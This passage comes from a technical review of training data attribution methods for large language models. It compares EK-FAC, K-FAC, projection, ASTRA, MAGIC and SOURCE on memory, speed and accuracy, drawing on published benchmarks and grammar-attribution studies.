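Kronfluence computes scores for linear and two-dimensional convolutional layers, which covers a transformer's attention and MLP weights but not its embeddings or normalization parameters. Liu and colleagues' library also supports embeddings and normalization parameters, but the two-sided projection does not apply to normalization weights because their gradients are not sums of outer products. Their large-scale tests included only the linear layers in the attention and MLP blocks.

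Bergson users can save gradients to disk or stream the training data past a fixed set of queries. For saved gradients, Bergson offers approximate nearest-neighbor search, which avoids comparing a query with every stored example. Grosse and colleagues doubted that this would work well for influence scores. The inverse curvature makes most directions about equally important, so a low-dimensional summary of a gradient may lose too much information.

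The largest model sizes in the table come from different calculations. Quirke and colleagues looked for the largest model that each method could handle on one machine with eight A100 GPUs. With Bergson, that was 72 billion parameters for gradient dot products but only 14 billion for EK-FAC. If the GPUs had 80 GB each, like those in the paper's other experiments, the machine had 640 GB. At four bytes per number, the full EK-FAC factors for Qwen2.5-14B would fit in that space, but those for Qwen2.5-32B would not.

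Liu and colleagues worked with a 110-billion-parameter model using slightly less memory, 564 GB on four H200s. They ran gradient dot products, K-FAC and EK-FAC, and for all three they first projected both sides of each layer's gradient to 64 dimensions. The projection reduces the numbers EK-FAC needs for the whole model from 737 billion to about 7 million, or 12,288 per layer. With a batch size of one, all three methods used 476 GB, so the curvature added no noticeable memory.

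As with LoGra, the resulting score treats the model as if each layer's weights could change in only 4,096 directions. The 110-billion-parameter result therefore doesn't show that full EK-FAC can run at that size. OLMo-3-7B was the largest model on which Liu and colleagues ran the full version of dattri-LLM. On one B200 GPU, scoring 64 queries took 57 minutes with full factors, with peak memory of 139 GB, and 2 minutes with projected factors, with peak memory of 40 GB.

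### How much of the speed comes from the software

Projection also explains most of the differences in speed. On Qwen2.5-3B with four H200s, dattri-LLM's EK-FAC processed 116 training sequences per second, compared with about one per second for Bergson and Kronfluence, which used full, unprojected factors.

A smaller test on Pythia-410M separates the two effects. Liu and colleagues scored 1,024 sequences on one A40 GPU, with the same batch size for every library. The table gives the EK-FAC times in seconds:

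| Library | Factors | 1 query | 16 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| dattri-LLM | Full | 223 | 230 |
| Bergson | Full | 278 | 461 |
| Kronfluence | Full | 347 | 360 |
| dattri-LLM | 64 × 64 projection | 58 | 59 |
| LogIX | 64 × 64 projection | 143 | 146 |

When all used full factors, dattri-LLM was 1.2 to 2 times as fast as the others. Switching to projected factors made it about four times faster. When both dattri-LLM and LogIX used projected factors, dattri-LLM was 2.5 times as fast. On the Qwen models from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, its K-FAC and EK-FAC runs averaged 3.8 times LogIX's speed.

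Each of these comparisons comes from the developers of one of the libraries, and the results depend on the setup. In Liu and colleagues' throughput test, the largest model that Kronfluence's EK-FAC could handle had 3 billion parameters. Quirke and colleagues ran Kronfluence's EK-FAC on a 14-billion-parameter model after replacing the library's sharding function, which failed when some parameters were frozen.

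At 110 billion parameters, the search itself is slow even with projection. With gradient dot products, dattri-LLM processed 6.9 sequences per second, each 512 tokens long, on the four H200s. At that rate, 10 million sequences would take about 17 days. EK-FAC ran at 5.6 sequences per second, but this figure includes the time spent fitting the curvature, a step that a longer search would not repeat.

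### Mixture-of-experts models

A mixture-of-experts layer replaces one large MLP with many smaller ones, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. Attribution software usually looks for standard linear layers to measure. Quirke and colleagues report that Bergson and Kronfluence can handle experts stored as separate linear layers, as in older implementations. Recent implementations often merge the experts' weights into one large array, and then neither library tracks the experts or the router. The scores cover only the remaining layers, even though the experts usually hold most of the parameters.

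For parameters outside its supported layer types, dattri-LLM can record a materialized gradient for a whole batch. That gradient isn't enough for K-FAC or EK-FAC, which need each token's activations and output gradients. Liu and colleagues' scaling tests used only dense models, which have no mixture-of-experts layers.

Even with full software support, experts can make the curvature much larger. Each one receives different tokens and therefore needs its own factors. If the example layer's 16,384 outputs are divided among $E$ experts, EK-FAC needs

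$$EM^2+\frac{P^2}{E}+MP$$

numbers. With 64 experts, that is 17 times the number of weights, because there are 64 separate input factors. If the router sends each token to two of the 64 experts, an average expert also receives only one token in 32, so fitting its factors equally well takes 32 times as much text. Two-sided projection would remove most of the memory problem but not the need for more text.

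### What published studies have covered

The largest attribution studies cover fewer parameters than their model sizes suggest, while the largest software test covers very little data:

| Work | Largest model | Weights covered | Training text scored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grosse and colleagues | 52 billion | MLP only | At least 5.1 billion tokens in most experiments |
| Ruis and colleagues | 35 billion | MLP only | 2.5 billion tokens |
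| Liu and colleagues, speed test | 110 billion | Attention and MLP, projected | 262,144 tokens |

Grosse and colleagues estimated how much text they needed to search from the highest scores among 5 million sequences. The number of sequences above a given score fell roughly as a power of that score. Extending this pattern, they calculated that for most queries, searching about 5 million unfiltered sequences would find ten as influential as the top ten from their word-matching filter. They searched at least twice as many. This shows that the search could match the filter, but it may still have missed the most influential text in the whole pretraining set.

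Ruis and colleagues studied two models from Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. They used 40 factual and 40 mathematical questions for each model, which was about the most they could handle because all the compressed query gradients had to be in memory during a single pass over the documents. They compressed these gradients with a faster, approximate version of the low-rank method of Grosse and colleagues. They fitted the curvature and computed the training gradients on the pretrained models but took the query gradients from fine-tuned versions, which answered questions better. This avoids a second curvature fit but assumes that fine-tuning doesn't change the effects of pretraining data.

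The 5 million documents were a sample from throughout pretraining. Ruis and colleagues found that the models relied more on individual documents for factual answers than for mathematical reasoning. Searching a sample is therefore more likely to miss important sources for a factual answer than for a mathematical one, however accurate the inverse-Hessian approximation is.

On small models, it is feasible to search the whole training set. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* used Kronfluence to fit EK-FAC on all 2.4 million sentences of a training set and score each one for 15 grammatical phenomena. The study did this for the attention and MLP weights of five models with 67 million parameters each. Fitting and scoring took 190 GPU hours in total. The study also trained 270 other models to test the scores by removing data, and training all 275 took about 5,700 hours on faster GPUs.

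## Whether a closer inverse gives better attribution

The case for a better inverse-Hessian approximation rests on the claims that the method comes closer to the damped inverse and that a closer inverse predicts retraining better. Much of the evidence so far concerns only the first. Grosse and colleagues validated EK-FAC against the PBRF, which the damped formula describes by construction, and EOGP's tests on OLMo 2 measured agreement with EK-FAC. Li and colleagues blamed errors in the inverse for poor results on LoRA models but did not test an accurate inverse. The second claim has to be tested because the formula describes a model that stays near its trained state, and retraining can move it away from that state.

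A controlled test changes only the inverse and keeps the trained model, the gradients and the retrained models the same. Two studies from 2025 do this on networks small enough to retrain thousands of times.

### Five curvature matrices on a small network

Hong and colleagues trained perceptrons on 1,617 images of handwritten digits, each 8 by 8 pixels. The networks had at most about 10,000 parameters, so the researchers could compute the exact Hessian and all its eigenvectors. They then replaced the Hessian with four successive approximations: the Gauss-Newton matrix, its block-diagonal version, EK-FAC and K-FAC. After each step they measured the LDS and the error of the inverse.

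Matrices with less error gave attributions with a higher LDS. The Hessian did best or tied with Gauss-Newton for best, followed by block-diagonal Gauss-Newton, EK-FAC and K-FAC. The Hessian did well even though the pseudo-inverse kept its larger negative eigenvalues, which most methods remove.

The table divides the total change from the Hessian to K-FAC among the four steps. Each cell gives a step's share of the added error, then its share of the lost LDS. The last column is a simple average over the eight combinations of training length, depth and width in the paper.

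| Step | 10 epochs | 100 epochs | 1,000 epochs | Average of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hessian to Gauss-Newton | 4%, 72% | 3%, 19% | 0%, 5% | 3%, 24% |
| Gauss-Newton to block-diagonal | 7%, 13% | 13%, 26% | 8%, 47% | 13%, 29% |
| Block-diagonal to EK-FAC | 30%, −2% | 27%, 30% | 51%, 9% | 31%, 15% |
| EK-FAC to K-FAC | 60%, 18% | 58%, 24% | 41%, 39% | 53%, 31% |

Hong and colleagues conclude that K-FAC's inaccurate eigenvalues account for most of the error and most of the lost attribution quality. The figures support the conclusion about error. The step from EK-FAC to K-FAC, which changes only the eigenvalues, adds the most error in six of the eight settings. But it causes the largest loss of LDS in only two settings, and never accounts for more than 46% of the total loss. Ignoring the links between layers lowers LDS by almost as much on average, while adding a quarter as much error.

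A step's effect on the inverse therefore poorly predicts its effect on attribution. After 10 epochs, replacing the Hessian with Gauss-Newton adds only 4% of the error but causes 72% of the lost LDS. One likely reason is that the error measure weights each direction by the size of the training gradients there, so errors in flat directions barely change it, even though those directions matter most in the influence score.

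Which approximation does the most harm also depends on the network. The Gauss-Newton matrix gets closer to the Hessian as training continues, so replacing the Hessian matters less. Deeper networks have stronger links between layers, and K-FAC's eigenvectors match the true ones less well. Correcting the eigenvalues can't fix either problem. Every method's LDS fell with depth, and the gaps between methods widened.

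These figures are shares of a loss, so they don't show its size. By 1,000 epochs the methods' results were close, and a better matrix improved attribution only slightly. Hong and colleagues also warn that their results may not transfer to larger models or to transformers, which share weights across tokens.

### Correcting EK-FAC with a few hundred iterations

ASTRA, the method that *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* introduces, improves the inverse without building any large matrix. It runs the same kind of iteration as LiSSA but uses EK-FAC to choose the size and direction of each step. Write $P$ for EK-FAC's curvature matrix and $b$ for the query gradient. Each step computes

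$$v_{t+1}=v_t-\eta\,(P+\tilde\lambda I)^{-1}\big[(\tilde G_t+\lambda I)v_t-b\big],$$

where $\tilde G_t$ is the Gauss-Newton matrix of a new minibatch and $\tilde\lambda$ is a separate damping value for EK-FAC. The term in brackets is the error that remains in the linear system. LiSSA subtracts a small multiple of it. ASTRA first multiplies it by EK-FAC's inverse, a technique called preconditioning, so flat directions get long steps and steep ones get short steps.

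If the iteration starts from zero with $\eta=1$ and equal damping values, its first step gives exactly EK-FAC's answer. ASTRA starts from that answer, and later steps correct it toward the true damped Gauss-Newton inverse. The choice of $P$ affects only how fast the iteration converges.

The two-input layer in which EK-FAC had the wrong eigenvectors shows the correction at work. With damping 1, full steps and no sampling noise, the values of $g_q^\top(G+\lambda I)^{-1}g_m$ for the two training gradients are:

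| Steps after EK-FAC | Training gradient $(2,1)$ | Training gradient $(3,1)$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.100 | −0.100 |
| 3 | 0.140 | −0.140 |
| 5 | 0.156 | −0.156 |
| Exact | 0.167 | −0.167 |

Five steps bring both values within about 6% of the exact ones. The correction also restores the links between layers, because $\tilde G_t$ includes them.

Preconditioning also reduces the number of steps needed. Suppose EK-FAC estimates the damped curvatures in the two-parameter example as 8 and 0.25 instead of 10.1 and 0.2. Each full step multiplies the error by −0.26 in the steep direction and 0.2 in the flat one. The error falls below 1% in four steps, compared with about 230 for LiSSA. Steps have to be smaller with real minibatches. In the paper's experiments, ASTRA usually converged in fewer than 200 iterations with a step size of 0.01 on all four tasks. LiSSA can take thousands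 of iterations, and its best step size ranged from 0.01 to 1.

The researchers compared ASTRA with EK-FAC on MNIST, FashionMNIST, CIFAR-10, two regression datasets, and GPT-2 fine-tuned on WikiText-2. Both methods used the same damping, so the comparison isolates the effect of the inverse approximation. ASTRA had a higher LDS in almost every setting, reaching about 0.5 in many of them with a single model.

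The largest gain was for ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10. With scores averaged over several trained models, the LDS rose from 0.25 for EK-FAC to 0.6 for ASTRA. EK-FAC makes extra assumptions for convolutional layers, such as treating the derivatives at different image positions as uncorrelated, so ASTRA had more error to correct. This result is the strongest evidence that a closer inverse can predict retraining better. It is less informative about transformers, whose linear layers don't need those assumptions.

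Like LiSSA, ASTRA has the disadvantage of needing separate iterations for every query. When a program has to compute gradients for millions of training sequences anyway, 200 products on minibatches add little computation. But if the gradients are already stored, a new query otherwise needs only dot products between short vectors, and the iterations would dominate the computation. The largest model in the tests was GPT-2.

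### Following the training run instead

An LDS of 0.5 or 0.6 still leaves a lot unexplained. Results from a different kind of method, which differentiates through the steps of training and needs no inverse, suggest that much of the rest is predictable.

Suppose training uses plain gradient descent with step size $\eta$, and one example gets extra weight $\epsilon$ at every step. Differentiating the update rule shows how the effect on the parameters builds up:

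$$\frac{d\theta_{k+1}}{d\epsilon}=(I-\eta H_k)\frac{d\theta_k}{d\epsilon}-\eta\,g_{m,k}.$$

Here $H_k$ and $g_{m,k}$ are the Hessian and the training gradient at step $k$. Each step adds a push from the example, and later steps shrink earlier pushes along directions with positive curvature. If the Hessian and the gradient never changed, the total after $T$ steps would be

$$\frac{d\theta_T}{d\epsilon}=-\eta\sum_{j=0}^{T-1}(I-\eta H)^j g_m,$$

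which is the series that LiSSA sums. If training converges, it approaches $-H^{-1}g_m$, the classical influence formula. If training stops earlier, a direction with curvature $\mu$ gets a weight of

$$\frac{1-(1-\eta\mu)^T}{\mu}$$

instead of $1/\mu$. With 100 steps of size 0.05 in the two-parameter example, the steep direction gets its full weight of 0.1, but the flat one gets 3.9 instead of 10. An exact, undamped inverse would overstate the example's effect in the flat direction. Damping of about 0.15 would match this weight, so the best damping depends partly on how long the model trained.

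When an example appears in training also matters. If the model trains for 100 more steps without the example, 61% of its effect remains in the flat direction and almost none in the steep direction. A formula that uses only the final model can't account for this timing, however accurate its inverse.

*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) computes the exact derivative through the real training run, including its minibatches and optimizer. It starts from the query gradient and moves backward through training one step at a time, measuring how much each example in that step's batch contributed. One backward pass gives the influence of every training example on one query.

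This pass needs the model's state at every training step. MAGIC saves some states and recomputes the others, so its computation grows somewhat faster than the length of training. Quirke and colleagues added a version that saves more states but whose computation grows only in proportion to that length. Training also has to be smooth, meaning that a small change in the data weights changes the derivative only slightly. Many standard training procedures are not smooth and need to be adjusted.

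SOURCE, a compromise introduced by Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024) in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, divides training into a few segments and treats the gradients and the Hessian as constant within each. Each segment then has a short formula like the one above, which EK-FAC can evaluate. The paper's experiments used six saved checkpoints. SOURCE can handle training that stopped early or had several stages, and it can account for the learning rate and optimizer.

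Quirke and colleagues compared these methods on GPT-2 fine-tuned on WikiText, with 50 queries and 400 retrained models:

| Method | What it uses | LDS | Pearson correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Every training step | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| SOURCE | Several checkpoints | 0.39 | 0.43 |
| EK-FAC | Final model | 0.26 | 0.30 |
| TrackStar | Final model, compressed gradients | 0.18 | 0.21 |

Ilyas and Engstrom report similar gaps after removing random sets of 1% of the training data. MAGIC reached 0.96 on ResNet-9, compared with 0.25 for existing methods, and 0.97 on the language model Gemma-2B, where existing methods did no better than chance.

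### Inverse error, randomness and the final checkpoint

MAGIC's scores are so high partly because its task is easier to get exactly right. Ilyas and Engstrom predict how one particular model would have turned out if it had been trained on different data, with the same starting parameters and data order. Quirke and colleagues' software removes examples by setting their weight to zero, which leaves the rest of the run unchanged, so the retrained models differ from the original only because of the missing data.

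Most LDS tests instead compare predictions with the average outcome of retraining with new random choices. Ilyas and Engstrom split the error in predicting a single new run into a part that a better method could remove and a part that comes from training randomness. The second part is zero when the random choices are fixed, so MAGIC's 0.98 doesn't show how well it would predict a fresh run. Its estimates could, however, be averaged over many runs to predict the average outcome.

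Randomness can lower an ordinary LDS in two ways, one of which is that variation among the retrained models adds noise to the outcomes. For the GPT-2 test, the ASTRA experiments retrained 10 models on each of 100 subsets. If the noise ratio that Vary and colleagues estimated for GPT-2 applies, a perfect method could still reach an LDS of about 0.98, so noise in the outcomes would explain little of the shortfall on that test.

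The scores also depend on the randomness of a single training run, because they use the gradients of one trained model. Averaging scores over several trained models reduces this problem, and it helped ASTRA more than EK-FAC. On FashionMNIST, the benefit of a more accurate inverse became much clearer after averaging. The researchers suggest that an inaccurate inverse limits attribution accuracy in some settings and other assumptions limit it in others, so fixing one may have little visible effect until the other is fixed too.

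Even a noise-free LDS can miss real effects. Mlodozeniec and colleagues point out that an example can greatly change the distribution of outcomes over training runs without changing its mean. Because the LDS averages over runs, a method that detects such a change doesn't score higher for it.

In the fixed-run test on GPT-2, randomness cannot explain the gap between EK-FAC's 0.26 and MAGIC's 0.98. Linearity cannot explain it either, because MAGIC also adds up first-order effects of individual examples. The remaining possible causes are errors in EK-FAC's inverse and the limits of describing a whole training run by its final model. SOURCE also relies on EK-FAC, so its 0.13 lead over EK-FAC comes mainly from using more of the run. The other 0.6 of the gap could come from either cause. Running ASTRA and MAGIC on the same retrained models would help separate the two causes, but none of these studies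 did so.

Quirke and colleagues recommend the method closest to full differentiation that a user's resources allow, but many users cannot follow the training run because the developers of models such as Llama and Qwen release only the final weights. For the pretraining of these models, an influence function at the final checkpoint is the main option, and a better inverse is one of the few ways to improve it.

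### Accuracy after sixteen training steps

Liu and colleagues tested attribution on larger models by making the training run very short. They trained GPT-2, Qwen2.5-1.5B and OLMo-3-7B on 512 short texts for 16 steps. They repeated the run 50 times, each time leaving out one text, and measured the change in loss on 64 other texts. The table gives the rank correlation between predicted and measured changes, followed by the time to score all 64 queries on one B200 GPU. A dash means the method exceeded the memory or disk limits.

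| Method | GPT-2 | Qwen2.5-1.5B | OLMo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | 0.83, 21 min | – | – |
| AdamW-influence, all weights | 0.85, 19 min | – | – |
| AdamW-influence, 8,192 weights per layer | 0.76, 28 s | 0.64, 103 s | 0.63, 170 s |
| SOURCE | 0.77, 14 min | 0.28, 7.8 h | – |
| EK-FAC, full | 0.66, 17 s | 0.43, 7.5 min | 0.40, 57 min |
| EK-FAC, 64 × 64 projection | 0.70, 15 s | 0.42, 50 s | 0.30, 126 s |
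| TrackStar | 0.52, 34 s | 0.33, 4.8 min | 0.37, 6.1 min |

The EK-FAC rows show results from Liu and colleagues' own software. Bergson's full EK-FAC had nearly the same accuracy on the two smaller models but took about ten times as long.

Projected EK-FAC performed about as well as the full version on GPT-2 and Qwen. On OLMo its correlation was a quarter lower, though it was 27 times faster. The small differences on GPT-2 and Qwen mean little, since every query uses the same 50 removed texts and each model was trained with only one random seed. The drop on OLMo suggests that a 64 by 64 projection, adequate on smaller models, may be too small for a 7-billion-parameter one.

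AdamW-influence follows the steps of training and accounts for how the AdamW optimizer rescales gradients. The version in the table with 8,192 weights per layer averages the scores from ten random sets of that size. It was more accurate than full EK-FAC on all three models, and on OLMo it took a twentieth of the time. In this test, modeling the optimizer's steps mattered more than using a detailed curvature matrix. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (2026) found that the dominant error in methods that follow training comes from a mismatch with the training configuration, and introduced AdamW-influence to remove it.

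The setup is unfavorable to influence functions because 16 steps are far too few for the parameters to converge along most directions. The true response along a flat direction then depends on the number and size of the steps, and a more exact inverse could move the score away from the true response. The results are therefore weak evidence about models trained for much longer. They also don't show that methods that follow training are always better, since SOURCE beat EK-FAC on GPT-2 but did worse on Qwen, where it took nearly eight hours.

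MAGIC computes the exact derivative, but its correlation was only 0.83. Removing a text completely is a larger change than the infinitesimal one a derivative describes, and removing just one text changes the loss so little that rounding errors can matter. A correlation of 0.66 may therefore be closer to the best achievable result than it looks.

### Finding the sentences that taught a model grammar

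*Under the Influence*, a study from November 2026, tests attribution on models trained from scratch on up to 5.6 billion tokens. For each grammatical construction, such as the agreement in "the boy hurt himself", the researchers trained one model on the full text and another on the same text without the sentences that contain the construction. They kept only the test items that the first model got right and the second got wrong, so the removed sentences had plausibly taught the first model the answer. They did the same for facts, such as the capital of a country.

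For each item, they ranked training sentences by influence on the correct version minus influence on the incorrect one, then counted how many of the top ten came from the removed set. K-FAC did best on all four grammatical constructions, TrackStar did best on facts, and a plain gradient comparison did worst.

With the best methods, 86% of the top ten came from the removed set for sentences such as "there are few cars", but only 30% did for reflexives such as "himself". A word-matching search found the reflexives perfectly. For facts, the share was at most 35%. Removing the supporting sentences had lowered accuracy on facts by less than four points, which suggests that the models also relied on other text.

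K-FAC's results on grammar fit the idea that a better curvature approximation improves attribution. TrackStar's lead on facts may instead come from its correction for shared query templates, which doesn't bring its approximation closer to the inverse Hessian.

The researchers also checked whether EK-FAC's corrected eigenvalues improved on K-FAC. The table gives the average share of correct sentences in the top ten over the four constructions, using a smaller sample of 500,000 sentences per construction:

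| Method | Damping setting 0.01 | Damping setting 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC, compressed after applying the inverse | 55.4% | 56.1% |
| K-FAC, compressed after applying the inverse | 55.0% | 55.9% |
| K-FAC, inverse and compression combined | 52.7% | 54.1% |

The correction gained less than half a percentage point. In a smaller comparison with 16 query pairs per construction, EK-FAC and K-FAC scores had rank correlations of at least 0.97 when the rest of the calculation was the same. The method of compression made a much larger difference. Scores from randomly projected gradients had correlations of 0.20 to 0.75 with scores from full training gradients and rank-32 query gradients. That comparison changes two kinds of compression at once, so it doesn't show which one altered the rankings.

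This seems to conflict with Hong and colleagues, who found that K-FAC's eigenvalues caused the most error. Damping probably explains much of the difference, because it can shrink the effect of eigenvalue errors, and Hong and colleagues used a pseudo-inverse without it. For example, if a direction's true curvature is 0.001 times the average for its layer and K-FAC estimates it at 0.01 times the average, then without damping K-FAC gives the direction a tenth of its proper weight. With damping of 0.1 times the average, the correct weight is 9.9 and K-FAC's is 9.1, an error of only 8%.

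The measures differ as well. The LDS depends on the scores of all the examples in a subset, so changes in many small scores can lower it. The grammar test uses only the ten highest scores and counts any sentence from the removed set as correct, even if that sentence had little effect by itself. It also counts useful sentences outside the set as mistakes, such as "The boy hurt his knee", which may help a model learn when to write "himself". A method could therefore improve its estimates of individual effects without finding more of the removed sentences.

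Scale could matter too, since Hong and colleagues' networks were over 10,000 times smaller than the GPT-2-type models. But the two studies differ in too many other ways to isolate its effect. Each model in the grammar study also came from a single random seed. Comparing K-FAC and EK-FAC on one set of retrained models while varying the damping would test the most likely explanation. Hong and colleagues leave a systematic study of damping to future work.
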